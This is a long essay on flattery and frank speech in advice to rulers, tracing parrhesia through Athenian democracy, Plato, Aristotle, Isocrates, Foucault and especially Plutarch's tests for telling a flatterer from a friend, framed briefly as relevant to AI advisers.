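# Flatterers and frank friends: advice to rulers from classical Greece to AI advisers

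## Flattery and frank speech in classical Greece

Rulers, whether kings, presidents or assemblies, rely on other people for most of what they need to know to decide about wars, taxes and laws. These advisers usually depend on the ruler for their income, their rank and sometimes their lives, so they have a reason to say what the ruler would like to hear. Writers on politics have discussed this problem since the fifth century BC, often by contrasting the flatterer with the frank friend. A flatterer says or does what pleases another person, for gain, whether or not it is true or good for that person. A frank friend is an adviser who aims at the other person's good and is willing to cause pain to serve it. Both offer counsel, which, unlike a command, leaves the listener the right to decide. Liberty Fund's *Counsel, Command and English Renaissance Politics*, which draws on the work of the historian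 Joanne Paul, notes that counsel reduces a ruler's authority if the ruler must follow it, but can be useless if the ruler may ignore it.

The same question now arises for AI advisers, since people in power have begun to ask AI systems for judgement as well as facts. An adviser or AI system acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or a body. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. That definition does not cover what a good adviser does when the principal wants something foolish, or would prefer not to hear about it.

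### Frank speech in democratic Athens

The Greek word for frank speech, *parrhesia*, literally means "saying everything". It came to mean telling someone an unwelcome truth openly, usually at some risk to the speaker. Faitini and Ghia (2014), in *Parrhesia-I. Presentation*, trace the word to the end of the fifth century BC and find that in Athens it was at first more a mark of free citizenship than of telling the truth. In Euripides' play *Ion*, the hero hopes his mother is Athenian, because he would inherit parrhesia from her. He says a foreigner has to keep a slave's mouth even if people call him a citizen.

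Athenians used *isegoria* for the equal right to address the assembly and *parrhesia* for a speaker's willingness to speak frankly. Teresa Bejan's *Two Concepts of Freedom (of Speech)* (2020) treats the two as distinct ideas that the English phrase "freedom of speech" conflates. A citizen whose right to speak was secure could still use it to flatter the crowd.

Not everyone admired parrhesia. Plato's *Republic* describes a democratic city full of frank speech, where everybody also does as he likes. The orator Demosthenes complained that the Athenians now allowed frankness even to slaves and foreigners but would not tolerate it about the city's own interests. The philosopher Democritus, whom Faitini and Ghia also quote, had a more practical worry. He said that frank speech belongs to freedom, but that the danger lies in picking the right moment. The Greek word for this is *kairos*, meaning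 the moment and manner in which frank advice can do good.

Athens had no king, so the first ruler whom Athenian writers showed among flatterers was the people, the *demos*. Aristophanes joked about this in the 420s BC in *Knights*, where Demos is an old householder whose slaves compete to please him. *Dangerous Counsel* (Landauer 2019) argues that the comparison between demos and tyrant was more than an insult from the rich, because it described a real feature of the constitution. Magistrates had to answer questions before taking office and submit to a review after leaving it. A speaker in the assembly could be prosecuted for an illegal proposal, with penalties from a token fine to death. But the ordinary citizens who voted in the assembly and sat on the juries answered to nobody for their votes. Speakers were therefore in much the same position as advisers at a tyrant's court, since they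 could be held to account but the power they advised could not.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Landauer discussed two episodes from the war with Sparta that show how this worked. In 415 BC the general Nicias spoke against a proposed invasion of Sicily in the assembly. When that failed, he tried to frighten the voters by describing the enormous force the expedition would need, but they became keener than before. Thucydides writes that "everyone alike fell in love with the enterprise". Almost none of the soldiers came home. In 406 BC, after a naval victory near the islands of Arginusai, a storm stopped the Athenians from rescuing their shipwrecked sailors. A speaker named Callixeinus proposed trying the generals together, by a single vote. When another speaker, Euryptolemus, objected that this was illegal, the crowd threatened him and shouted that nobody should stop the people from doing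 as they wished. The city executed six generals. The Athenians later regretted the executions and blamed Callixeinus, who died an outcast.

Advisers become cautious when their listener can punish bad advice but never has to answer for taking it. In Thucydides, a speaker named Diodotus makes a similar complaint during the debate of 427 BC over how to punish the rebel city of Mytilene. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, went further in *On the Peace*. In a passage that appears in Sententiae Antiquae's *Cancel This! Isocrates Navigates Freedom of Speech*, he tells the Athenians that their democracy has no parrhesia (frank speech), except for fools in the assembly and comic poets in the theatre. He adds that the Athenians resent people who correct them as much as they resent people who plot against the city. Aristotle writes in *Politics* that where decrees of the assembly override the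 law, the people "becomes a monarch", and the demagogue is to the people what the flatterer is to the tyrant.

The 2021 review of Landauer's book in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* accepts its main thesis but criticizes two omissions. Landauer passes over the gods, to whom Athenians also thought themselves answerable, and makes little use of inscriptions, which would have shown how the demos took credit for decrees while singling out the advisers who had proposed them. The analogy between the demos and a tyrant is also limited, because Athens had two checks that a tyrant's court lacked. Many of the Athenians who voted for the Sicilian expedition sailed on it themselves, and rival speakers could contradict a flatterer in front of everybody. The analogy still holds for accountability, and that point does not depend on whether Aristophanes or Aristotle liked democracy.

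### Plato on pleasure and the good

Plato gave flattery its first careful definition in the *Gorgias*, a conversation between Socrates and some admirers of rhetoric. Socrates observes that a body or a soul can seem to be in good condition when it is not. Four arts look after their real condition: gymnastic and medicine for the body, and legislation and justice for the soul. Each art has an imitation that passes for the real art, and Socrates calls these imitations flattery. Self-adornment imitates gymnastic, cookery imitates medicine, sophistry imitates legislation and rhetoric imitates justice.

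Plato's Socrates says that flattery differs from the art it imitates in two ways. It "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", and it cannot explain what it does. A doctor has studied the patient and can give the cause of each treatment, while a cook has a knack for producing pleasure but has never looked into what pleasure is. Socrates imagines the two competing before a jury of boys, or of men as foolish as boys, over which foods are wholesome, and says the doctor would starve to death.

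The doctor loses because the jury cannot tell health from a pleasant taste, and a ruler choosing advisers is in the same position whenever he lacks the knowledge for which he is consulting them. Plato's definition does not require bad faith, so a cook who sincerely believes that honey cakes are good for children is still a flatterer. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory*, a recent article on the Greek idea of the flatterer, adds that on this definition the same activity, such as rhetoric, can be an art when one person practises it and flattery when another does.

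This rests on a stranger argument, that tyrants have no power. As Landauer explained it to Fitch, power is the ability to get what you really want, and people really want what is good for them, not what only seems good. Most people, including orators and tyrants, do not know what is good for them, so they will probably fail to get it. The tyrant who kills and confiscates as he pleases therefore does not get what he really wants. If that is right, an adviser who helps a ruler do whatever he likes does him no service, and real service would have to include changing what the ruler likes.

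The argument depends on the claim about ignorance, which almost nobody will accept about himself. The claim sounds insulting, and it seems to license any adviser to overrule any ruler. Landauer calls the argument a political failure, since no one in the dialogue takes it to heart. He thinks a second argument in the dialogue has better prospects. In this one, the adviser shows the ruler how often people who wanted the same things failed by their own standards. Callixeinus, for example, got his way and it destroyed him. Plato also set the dialogue at the height of the Athenian empire and wrote it for readers who knew that it had fallen. An adviser can use this second argument without claiming to know the ruler's good better than the ruler does. Timing is a problem for both arguments, because rulers usually ask for advice when they must act soon, and changing what somebody values takes longer.

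In his last work, the *Laws*, Plato described a king who did listen. The main speaker says that Cyrus, founder of the Persian empire, allowed free speech and honoured anyone who could give useful counsel, so that a wise man could share his wisdom with everyone. But Cyrus was always away at war and left his sons to the women and eunuchs of the palace, who let nobody oppose the boys and made everybody praise whatever they said or did. One son, Cambyses, killed the other and then lost the throne through drink and folly. Darius, who had not grown up as a prince, restored the kingdom, but he raised his own son Xerxes as Cambyses had been raised, with much the same result. The account is weak as history, and the speaker himself calls part of it "a kind of divination". It is interesting because it blames Cambyses' failure on a lifetime of agreement, which had made him unfit to rule long before he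 received any particular piece of bad advice.

Plato is also said to have tried advising rulers himself. According to ancient accounts, he visited Syracuse in Sicily three times, once under the tyrant Dionysius I and twice under his son, Dionysius II. Dion, a relative of the ruling house and a former student of his, hoped that Plato would improve the younger Dionysius. Courtiers saw a threat to their positions, and Dion went into exile. According to the biographer Diogenes Laertius, the elder Dionysius had Plato sold into slavery, and a buyer freed him. The letters attributed to Plato do not mention the sale, and many scholars doubt that he wrote them. The story was influential whether or not it was true, and the Tudor humanist Thomas Elyot later based a dialogue on it.

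### Aristotle on friends and flatterers

Plato had defined flattery by what it aims at, and his student Aristotle added the motive. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts people by how they handle giving pleasure and pain in everyday company. The obsequious man praises everything and never objects, because he thinks he should hurt nobody, and he wants nothing in return. The flatterer does the same for money or what money buys. The churlish man opposes everything and does not care whom he hurts. Between these extremes is a good disposition for which Greek had no name. Someone who has it prefers to please, but he refuses when pleasing would be dishonourable or harmful. If going along with another person's plan would bring that person serious disgrace or injury, and objecting would cause only a little pain, he objects. Aristotle says that such a man, if he also feels affection, is very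 much what we call a good friend.

The obsequious man is easy to overlook, and he may be the more common danger at a court. A ruler who searches his advisers for hidden interests will find none in him, because he is honest about his motives and has nothing to gain, but that doesn't make his advice any better.

Aristotle also explained why flattery works in *Book 8* of the same treatise. He wrote that most people would rather be loved than love, and that a flatterer is a friend of lower standing, or someone pretending to be one and to love more than he is loved. People who want honour from good judges have a related weakness, because they want to confirm the opinion they already hold of themselves. Good friends, by contrast, neither go wrong nor let each other go wrong.

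These problems are worse under a tyrant. Aristotle writes later in the *Politics* that tyrants like bad men because they love flattery, and no one with a free man's spirit will stoop to it. A tyrant hates anybody who shows dignity or independence, and he distrusts his friends most of all because they are best placed to overthrow him. Landauer argued that the same adviser speaks more carefully when he can be ruined for his advice. Aristotle describes a selection effect, in which independent people leave or die and the court fills with those who remain. The two effects can operate together, and a promise not to punish criticism would remove only the adviser's reason to be careful. Aristotle's tyrant uses spies to find out what his subjects think, but the fear of informers stops people from speaking their minds.

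### From the assembly to the court

Isocrates advised a king to welcome criticism some years before he told the Athenians that they could not bear it. In *To Nicocles*, he tells the young ruler of Salamis in Cyprus to count as his most faithful friends those who criticise his mistakes, not those who praise everything he says or does. The king should grant free speech to people of good judgement, so that they can help him when he is in doubt, and he should distinguish artful flatterers from loyal servants. But a king needs good judgement to recognise it in others, and Isocrates offers little help with that beyond telling him to test his companions severely and pay close attention to what men say about one another. Plutarch later wrote an essay on such tests.

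Ion hoped to inherit parrhesia from an Athenian mother, but at a court the king granted it to people he had picked. The court became the usual setting for frank speech after Alexander's successors replaced many self-governing cities with kingdoms. The French philosopher Michel Foucault described the change in his Berkeley lectures, *Discourse and Truth* (1983). In his account, frank speech moved from the public square to the royal court, where advisers had a duty to help the king decide and to keep him from abusing his power. A ruler who punished honest advisers showed himself a tyrant. The people were now a silent third party, for whom the adviser might speak. Faitini and Ghia describe the same change as a move from politics into ethics, in which parrhesia survived as a private virtue of counsellors and teachers while isegoria died out as a political idea. The democratic and courtly forms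 overlapped, though, since Isocrates was writing to Nicocles while Athens was still a democracy. Atack notes in *Plato, Foucault and the conceptualisation of parrhēsia* that Foucault conceded the overlap when his audience pressed him on the sequence.

Foucault's account of frank speech (parrhesia) has been more influential and more disputed. He gave it five features: the speaker says exactly what he thinks, what he says is true, he takes a risk by saying it, he criticises someone more powerful than himself, and he speaks from duty when he could have kept quiet. Foucault treats the speaker's courage as evidence of his sincerity. A grammar teacher who tells children the truth does not use parrhesia because he risks nothing, and a king usually does not for the same reason. Foucault's standard example is Plato facing Dionysius. Foucault contrasts parrhesia with rhetoric, which helps a speaker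 persuade people whether or not he believes what he says.

The rhetorician Arthur Walzer replied that the ancients also recognized artful and feigned frankness. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Latin handbook of the first century BC, treats frank speech as a technique. A speaker may soften a rebuke with praise so that the audience can bear it, or say he fears their anger and then tell them something they are delighted to hear. Atack objects that Foucault cast Socrates as the weaker party speaking up to the strong, when in most of Plato's dialogues Socrates controls the conversation and the people answering him run the risk.

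Walzer is more convincing than Foucault on ancient practice. Foucault knew that the Roman teacher Quintilian had listed parrhesia among the figures of speech, and he could separate it from rhetoric only by calling it a figure without artifice. His definition still describes an ideal that many Greek writers held, but it has a serious flaw as a guide for rulers because it treats visible daring as a sign of honesty. Flatterers who know that a king admires blunt men can be blunt about things that do not matter to him.

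## Plutarch's tests for telling a flatterer from a friend

Flatterers who pass for blunt men are a main subject of Plutarch's *How One May Discern A Flatterer From A Friend*, an essay from around AD 100. Plutarch was a Greek biographer and moralist who lived under the Roman empire and served as a priest at Delphi. Isocrates had only recommended testing one's companions, but Plutarch describes a long series of tests and then explains how a real friend should criticise someone. The essay was still read in the Renaissance, when the humanist Erasmus translated it into Latin.

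Plutarch addressed *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* to Gaius Julius Antiochus Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene, a small kingdom on the upper Euphrates that Rome had annexed. Philopappus was a patron of art and literature, and Plutarch attended at least one great dinner he gave. The translator Frank Cole Babbitt, in his 1927 edition of the essay, thought it easy to infer that Philopappus needed the warning. Plutarch did not want honest people to avoid such men, and in another essay he urged philosophers to converse especially with men in power. Shiffman (2010), in *A Partial Cure for the Political Epicurean*, reads this second essay as an attempt to persuade a follower of Epicurus, whose school kept friendship private, that his attraction to political friendship was honourable.

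### Self-love and the skilled flatterer

The essay on flatterers begins with the patron's own character. Plutarch cites Plato's *Laws* for the idea that people who love themselves cannot judge themselves fairly, because love blinds them to the faults of whatever they love. Everyone is therefore his own first and greatest flatterer, and he lets in a second one to confirm what he already believes. An older English version, *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, calls self-love "that grand flatterer within". Plutarch says that wanting good qualities is natural, but thinking that one has them is dangerous. Cicero had similarly written in his dialogue on friendship that the man who flatters himself listens most eagerly to flatterers.

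Plutarch traces the whole problem to people's wish to have their opinion of themselves confirmed, which Aristotle had noticed in those who seek honour. If Plutarch is right, a king who dismisses all his flatterers will soon find new ones. His remedy is the maxim "Know thyself", which stood at Apollo's temple at Delphi, and he calls the flatterer an enemy of Apollo. He also reports that Alexander the Great said his need for sleep and his desire for women made him doubt the people who called him a god. Plutarch thinks that anyone who reviews his own failings in this way will see that he needs a friend to blame him more than one to praise him.

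Plutarch worries about the flatterer who passes for a friend. He sees no need for a treatise on the hungry parasite at a rich man's table, who is easy to recognise. Melanthius, for example, lived off the tyrant Alexander of Pherae. When people asked how Alexander had died, he said the stab had gone through the tyrant's ribs and into Melanthius's belly. The more dangerous flatterer is usually sober and always busy, wants to know every secret, and plays the friend as gravely as a tragic actor, never admitting that he flatters anybody. He prefers ambitious and honest people, as woodworm prefer sweet-scented timber, and he goes where there is power, so flattery "oftentimes overturns kingdoms and principalities".

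Misfortune exposes a flatterer, because he leaves when his patron loses power, but by then the patron needs a real friend and has no time to find one. Plutarch compares waiting for that proof to tasting a drug to learn whether it is poisonous. He would rather test a friend early, as people check a coin before they have to spend it. But a suspicious patron can also drive out good friends. Plutarch compares the difficulty to sifting wheat mixed with a wild seed of about the same size, since a sieve either holds back both or lets both through. A patron can't identify a flatterer by pleasant manners or praise, because friends are pleasant and give praise too. Well-timed praise even makes later criticism easier to bear, because the listener believes that someone who is glad to praise him will blame him only when he must.

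### Constancy, imitation and praise

People make friends with those who share their tastes, so a skilled flatterer starts by adopting his patron's. Plutarch imagines him hunting with hounds to win over a huntsman, growing a beard and talking about triangles to win over a young scholar, then shaving and laughing in the street with a rich drinker. He repeats a story that while Plato was in favour with Dionysius at Syracuse, so many people drew geometrical figures that the palace filled with dust, and that their enthusiasm disappeared when Dionysius went back to wine and women. Plato himself was the same man in Syracuse as at his school in Athens, unlike the Athenian politician Alcibiades, who kept racehorses at home, cropped his hair and took cold baths in Sparta, drank hard in Thrace, and lived in luxury with the Persian governor Tissaphernes.

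The patron should therefore look for constancy, which he can test by pretending to change his mind. If he complains about a friend, the flatterer says he has long disliked the man; if he later praises the same friend, the flatterer gladly agrees. If he talks of retiring from public life, the flatterer says they should both have escaped years ago; if he then decides to stay, the flatterer calls retirement inglorious. Plutarch says he has no use for a friend who shifts and nods whenever he does, since his shadow does that better.

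Real friends also come to resemble each other, but mostly by accident. Plato's associates picked up his stoop, and Alexander's picked up his twisted neck. The flatterer copies on purpose, and Plutarch thinks he copies the faults because he cannot imitate anything worthwhile. Plutarch compares him to a chameleon, which can turn every colour except white. When Dionysius was losing his sight, his flatterers pretended to be losing theirs, bumping into one another at dinner and upsetting the dishes. Plutarch knew one man who sent away his wife because his friend had done the same, but kept visiting her in secret until the friend's wife found out. Flatterers even confess family troubles, real or invented, so that the patron will confide his own and then be afraid to break with them.

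Plutarch observes that the flatterer also ranks himself second to his patron in everything good and first in everything bad. He says that he runs well but the patron flies, and that when the patron laughed at the wrong moment, he himself nearly died laughing. This would be a useful sign if patrons read it correctly, but Plutarch notes that they instead suspect friends who show distress at their mistakes, which is how Dion lost favour with Dionysius.

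Friends and flatterers both give pleasure, so Plutarch distinguishes them by the purpose of that pleasure. He likens the flatterer to perfume, which only smells sweet, and the friend to a medicine that smells sweet and also heals. He seems to have the doctor and the cook of Plato's *Gorgias* in mind, but his own doctor is willing to please, prescribing a warm bath and good food whenever they would help and a foul-smelling drug only when nothing else will do. In the same way, a friend is often pleasant and always useful. A patron cannot see a companion's aims, so Plutarch tells him to be suspicious of anyone who has never hurt his feelings or resisted his wishes. The Spartan king Agesilaus liked praise from people who were also willing to blame him.

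Plutarch asks whether praise is for the action or for the man. It is probably for the action if people give it when he is absent, if they praise anyone else who does the same thing, and if they want to live that way themselves. The most important sign is whether the man feels shame or regret about what they are praising. This is good advice for someone whose conscience still works, but it helps least when self-love, which Plutarch had named as the source of the trouble, has already affected his judgment.

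The worst kind of praise changes a man's conscience. Thucydides described how people in a civil war gave words new meanings, so that reckless daring became loyal courage and moderation became an excuse for cowards. Flatterers do the same to one man when they call his extravagance generosity, his cowardice self-preservation, his stinginess thrift and his bad temper spirit. Plutarch compares ordinary flatterers to servants who steal grain from the heap, and these flatterers to servants who steal the seed corn, because they damage the character from which later actions grow. The flatterers of the Sicilian tyrants Dionysius and Phalaris called their cruelty hatred of wickedness. A cruel man who believes this has lost the shame that might have stopped him, whereas a short man who believes he is tall soon finds out otherwise. Flatterers also told a Ptolemy of Egypt that his noisy religious excesses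 were piety, and Plutarch thinks flatterers' praise put Nero on the tragic stage.

On this account, a flatterer does harm by changing what a ruler values, as well as by misinforming him. A friend who only supplied accurate facts would not undo the change in values. He would also have to tell the ruler that he is being cruel, which challenges the ruler's judgement of himself.

Clever flatterers disguise their praise because shrewd patrons are on guard against open praise. They report compliments they claim to have heard from strangers in the market. They rush in to ask the patron about an accusation they have invented, wait for him to deny it, and then say that so generous a man could not have done it. Some ask for advice and leave declaring that they have heard the word of authority. King Mithridates of Pontus fancied himself a doctor, and some of his companions flattered him without a word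 by letting him cut and cauterise them. Others flatter silently by giving up a good seat to a rich man or abandoning an argument as soon as a powerful man takes the other side. They give themselves away by yielding to money and reputation, never to experience or virtue. To detect disguised praise of any kind, Plutarch suggests giving deliberately absurd advice, or making senseless corrections to a piece of writing, and seeing whether the other man calls them excellent.

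The philosopher Carneades, who led Plato's old school in the second century BC, used to say that riding is the only thing the sons of kings and rich men learn properly. Their teachers praise their schoolwork and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anyone who cannot ride, whether ruler or private citizen. The story is usually a joke about princes, but it also contains a method, which is to find a source of correction that has nothing to gain from the patron. The method works for riding because the failure is immediate and nobody can explain it away. A ruler who starts a foolish war may not see it fail for years, and by then his courtiers will have found somebody else to blame. The horse also has no interest in the rider's good, so a fall shows the rider that he has failed but not what he should have done.

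### Frankness as a disguise

Plutarch thinks frankness ought to be the one thing a flatterer doesn't copy from a friend, just as Patroclus didn't dare to touch Achilles' great spear when he borrowed his armour in the *Iliad*. But most people believe frankness is the language of friendship, so the flatterer has to copy that too. Plutarch compares this false frankness to a cushion that seems to resist the head and then gives way.

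Some flatterers earn a reputation for severity by being harsh to other people. They are rough with their servants, quick to find fault with their relatives and scornful of outsiders, until the patron thinks they would never say anything just to please him. They criticize the patron too, but only about trifles, such as a badly placed piece of furniture, his haircut or the care of his dog. If he neglects his children, insults his wife or squanders his money, they keep quiet. When somebody shows such a flatterer a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough and the copyist was careless.

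In the second century BC, the courtiers of one Ptolemy, probably the eighth, would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word, a line of verse or a point of history, because he posed as a lover of learning. When he turned to cruelty and violence, none of them opposed him. Plutarch compares them to a surgeon who uses his lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours. A visitor who heard these scholars contradict the king to his face could easily have concluded that people at his court spoke their minds. Counting an adviser's objections is therefore a poor way to judge him, and the patron has to notice which subjects the objections avoid.

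A bolder flatterer turns a rebuke into a compliment. When Alexander gave large gifts to a jester, a jealous courtier named Agis cried out that it was absurd. Alexander grew angry, and Agis explained that he was upset to see all the sons of Zeus so fond of flatterers and clowns, as Heracles and Dionysus had been. In the Roman Senate, a speaker announced that free men ought to speak frankly about the public good. Once the emperor Tiberius was listening, the speaker accused him of ruining his health by working day and night for the people. Both flatterers address someone of higher status, as Foucault required of frank speech, and for a moment they also seem to take the risk he required.

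Plutarch considers such tricks fairly minor. He takes more seriously the flatterers who accuse a man of the opposite of his real vice. Himerius told one of the stingiest rich men in Athens that he was a careless spendthrift who would starve along with his children. Titus Petronius accused the extravagant Nero of stinginess. Others urge savage rulers to stop being so merciful. Such a charge is comfortable to hear because the victim knows he is innocent of it, and if he tries to correct the supposed fault, he makes his real one worse.

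Antony's friends used the method when he was in love with Cleopatra. They called him cold and haughty, and said that she had left a great kingdom and was wearing out her life following his army like a concubine. Antony enjoyed these reproaches more than praise and did not see that they were drawing him towards her. Other flatterers encourage family quarrels by telling a man that he has been too humble with his brothers or his wife. Plutarch compares such false frankness to wine mixed with hemlock. He believed that wine was a remedy for hemlock, but that someone who drank the two together died faster because the wine carried the poison to the heart. Frankness is the usual remedy for flattery, so a patron who has learned to welcome frank men has no defence against a flatterer who sounds like one.

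### Favours, shameful requests and rivals

The next tests concern what people do for the patron. Plutarch divides the soul into a reasoning part and an emotional part, and says that a friend supports the patron's reason while a flatterer encourages whatever passion he finds there. The flatterer tells an angry man to punish and a frightened man to run. Strong feeling makes this hard to notice at the time, so Plutarch recommends watching small cases. If a man has eaten too much and is wondering whether to skip a meal, a friend tells him to be careful, while a flatterer orders a new dish. If the man has promised a loan and now regrets it, the flatterer reminds him how many expenses he has. A patron who knows his own greed and cowardice can see who always encourages them.

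Flatterers are often more eager than friends to do favours. They run about, look worried, and describe the enemies they have made on the patron's behalf. A friend may say nothing. The philosopher Arcesilaus, for example, visited a sick and penniless man, pretended to straighten his pillow, and left money under it. This contrast is of limited use to a patron, who cannot give anyone credit for favours he never discovers. Plutarch himself says that the nature of a service is a better guide than the way it is done.

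A friend asks to examine a project before he joins it, and promises to help if he is able and the thing is possible. A flatterer promises to help before he knows what the project is. If the task is dangerous or laborious, he finds an excuse, but he will do anything disgraceful, from arranging an affair to helping push a wife out of the house. A friend volunteers for expense and danger but asks the patron to leave him out of anything shameful. The Athenian general Phocion told Antipater, the Macedonian who had power over Greece, "You cannot use me as both friend and flatterer."

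Plutarch does not apply this rule very strictly. Just before stating it, he praises another philosopher, Lacydes, for his discreet loyalty to a friend on trial. The friend dropped a ring that held the evidence, and Lacydes hid it under his foot. He told nobody, which fits Plutarch's preference for modest favours. But hiding evidence from a court is hard to call honourable, and Plutarch does not seem to notice the difficulty. Loyalty evidently made the act look better to him, as it would to most patrons.

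Plutarch thinks the clearest difference is how each treats the patron's other friends. A true friend wants him to have many, but a flatterer cannot bear being compared with them. Plutarch likens the flatterer to a painter who had painted some cocks badly and told his servant to chase real ones away from the picture. If the flatterer cannot keep better men out, he grovels to them in public and slanders them in private. Medius, who led Alexander's flatterers, taught that slander was worth trying even when the victim could answer it, because even if the wound healed, the scar would remain.

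Plutarch says that such scars ate away at Alexander until he destroyed Callisthenes, his historian, Parmenio, his senior general, and Philotas, Parmenio's son. Alexander then put himself in the hands of Hagnon, Bagoas, Agesias and Demetrius, who dressed him up and worshipped him like an idol. Plutarch wrote more than four centuries later, and he does not explain what anybody said to Alexander about each of the three men. Blaming the courtiers may also excuse the king too easily. Still, the account adds to Aristotle's picture of how a tyrant's court fills with bad men, because in Plutarch's version the flatterers do some of the selecting. A court can therefore lose its frank members even if the ruler valued them at first.

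Alexander had not been easy to flatter. He was angry when he realised that the runner Crison of Himera had let him win a race, and he had joked about his own supposed divinity. Plutarch's examples suggest that a man can recognise flattery about his running and still fail to notice when a flatterer attacks his friends, perhaps because slander does not sound like praise.

### How a friend should criticise

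Plutarch says that few people have the courage to be frank with their friends, and even fewer know how, since many mistake abuse for frankness. Badly timed blame hurts the listener without improving him, and it makes a flatterer's company more attractive. Plutarch compares the listener to someone with sore eyes who moves out of a bright light into the shade. Like Aristotle's virtues, frankness should be a mean, in this case between servility and gratuitous rudeness.

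Plutarch's first rule is that the speaker must not seem to have a grievance of his own. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon cannot bear fairly mild criticism from Achilles, who has been wronged, but he accepts much harsher words from Odysseus, who speaks for the whole army. Plato followed this rule when he was out of favour at Syracuse. He asked to see Dionysius, the ruler, who expected complaints. Instead Plato asked whether it was right to ignore someone who had sailed to Sicily to do him good, meaning Aeschines, another follower of Socrates, whom the court had neglected. Dionysius embraced Plato and afterwards treated Aeschines with honour.

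Mockery spoils frankness too. When Philip of Macedon argued with a musician about harp playing, the musician silenced him by saying he hoped the king would never sink so low as to know more about it than he did. Plutarch admires that answer because it was polite and made its point, but he criticizes a remark Antiphon made to Dionysius. When Dionysius was discussing the best kind of bronze, Antiphon named the bronze the Athenians had used for statues of two famous tyrant-killers, and Dionysius had him put to death. The remark was brave, and a definition of frankness based on danger would have to give it credit. Because it helped no one, Plutarch gives it none.

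Plutarch's advice on timing, or *kairos*, rules out criticism over wine. He also thinks that people usually choose the wrong time to be frank, because they are afraid to correct a friend who is doing well and then pour out everything they have held back when he is ruined. He thinks a man most needs frank friends when he is succeeding, since a man who has failed has already learned his lesson from misfortune. When Perseus, the last king of Macedon, was winning, his companions Euctus and Eulaeus agreed with everything he did. After the Romans defeated him at Pydna in 168 BC, they reproached him bitterly for all his mistakes, and he stabbed them both to death. By contrast, when the Cynic philosopher Crates met the exiled statesman Demetrius of Phalerum, who was dreading a lecture, he spoke gently about exile and cheered him up. Plutarch reserves severity for when someone is being carried along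 by pleasure, anger or arrogance and can still stop.

A friend can also wait for an opening to criticise. Philip of Macedon, who had quarrelled with his wife and son, asked the visitor Demaratus whether the Greeks were getting on well. Demaratus replied that it was a fine thing for Philip to worry about harmony in Greece when his own household was full of strife. Plutarch also advises speaking to a friend soon after others have insulted him, when he may be humble enough to listen to advice presented as a way to silence his enemies. Plutarch's teacher Ammonius preferred to hint. When he noticed that some of his students had eaten too rich a lunch, he had his own servant beaten for the same fault while he looked at the students.

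Plutarch says that a friend should criticize in private. In one story, Pythagoras rebuked a devoted pupil in front of other people, the young man hanged himself, and Pythagoras never again corrected anyone in company. Alexander killed Cleitus at a drinking party, and Plutarch suspects that he was enraged less by the wine than because Cleitus seemed to restrain him in front of a crowd. Aristomenes, the tutor of the young Ptolemy V, slapped the king awake when he nodded off in front of an embassy. The king's flatterers pretended to be indignant and said that they would have spoken to him privately, and Ptolemy sent Aristomenes a cup of poison. The case shows how much a tactless act can help a flatterer, but it is also a difficult one for Plutarch's rule, because a private word after the embassy had left would have come too late.

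A critic with obvious faults of his own does better to include himself in the criticism, as Socrates did when he told young men that he needed to study virtue as much as they did. A little praise makes blame easier to take, particularly praise of the listener's own past conduct, since it invites him to live up to it. Comparing him with his contemporaries only makes him resentful.

Frankness also loses its effect when overused. Plutarch compares a friend who objects to everything with a doctor who wastes an expensive medicine on trivial complaints and has none left for a serious one. Most of the time the friend should begin with praise. After a wrong has been done, he should allow the other person an excuse, and say "You acted unbecomingly" rather than "You did wrong". Beforehand he can be much harsher, and may even accuse a brave man of cowardice to stir him into action, as Odysseus does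 to Achilles in a lost play by Sophocles. He should not leave straight after a painful criticism, since a man left angry will not listen next time.

### How well the tests work

A patron can carry out several of the tests alone. He can pretend to change his mind, offer absurd advice, ask for something disgraceful, and notice which of his impulses a companion always supports. But these tests work only if he knows what is absurd, disgraceful or impulsive, and flattery undermines that knowledge. Once courtiers have persuaded a tyrant that his cruelty is hatred of wickedness, he will not see an order to torture someone as shameful, so he will learn nothing from their willingness to carry it out. The tests work best early in a relationship, which is perhaps another reason to use them before trusting a companion.

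A courtier who agrees with a ruler's absurd suggestion may be a flatterer or may simply be frightened, a further difficulty that a private man like Philopappus would feel less. The test cannot distinguish the two, and dismissing the frightened man will not make the others braver. Also, if a king often says things he does not mean in order to see who will agree, his ministers can no longer tell his instructions from his tests. The tests do, however, catch Aristotle's obsequious man, who wants nothing in return, because they look at behaviour rather than motive.

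Other tests require information from someone outside the relationship. Alcibiades, for example, looked consistent to anyone who knew him in only one city. A patron cannot hear what a man says about him in his absence, and when he hears slander about another friend, he usually cannot tell whether it is true. He needs witnesses, but Medius and his circle would willingly have supplied them, and Plutarch offers no way to test a witness. Several people who do not know one another and do not want the same favours would be safer than one trusted informant.

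A clever flatterer can learn to pass most of the tests that don't put much of the ruler's favour at risk. Flatterers could read Plutarch's essay as easily as patrons could, and learn from it to keep their tastes steady, reject an absurd suggestion, and find fault now and then. A flatterer would have more trouble refusing a disgraceful service that the ruler badly wanted, bringing in an abler man who might replace him, or attacking a vice that the ruler loved, because he would lose the favour he came for. If he does these things regularly, the ruler is getting a friend's services whatever the motive. But he might do one of them once to gain trust for something larger, so a single instance should not count for much.

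Plutarch's rules for frankness make real friends harder to recognise. A friend who follows them praises first, objects rarely and in private, and finds a mild name for the fault, so he looks much like a flatterer. He may even accuse a brave man of cowardice, as Odysseus did with Achilles, and the flatterer Himerius also accused a man of a fault he did not have. Plutarch would answer that Odysseus was pushing Achilles towards courage, while Himerius was helping a miser to stay mean. The difference is real, but the person being rebuked can see it only if he has his own idea of what would be good for him.

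## Advice to kings from the Roman emperors to the medieval mirrors for princes

Plutarch's tests work only if the patron can still tell good conduct from bad. Seneca argued in *On Benefits* that powerful men usually lose this ability. He was a Roman philosopher who had been tutor and then minister to the emperor Nero, and he died a generation before Plutarch wrote his essay. He raises the point while discussing how to repay a favour to a man who has everything. He answers that such a man still lacks somebody to tell him the truth. His friends compete to deceive him as pleasantly as possible, so he comes to believe that he is as great as they say. He starts useless wars, breaks off a peace he needed, and thinks it shameful to change his mind. Eventually he gets so used to hearing pleasant things that he no longer knows what truth is.

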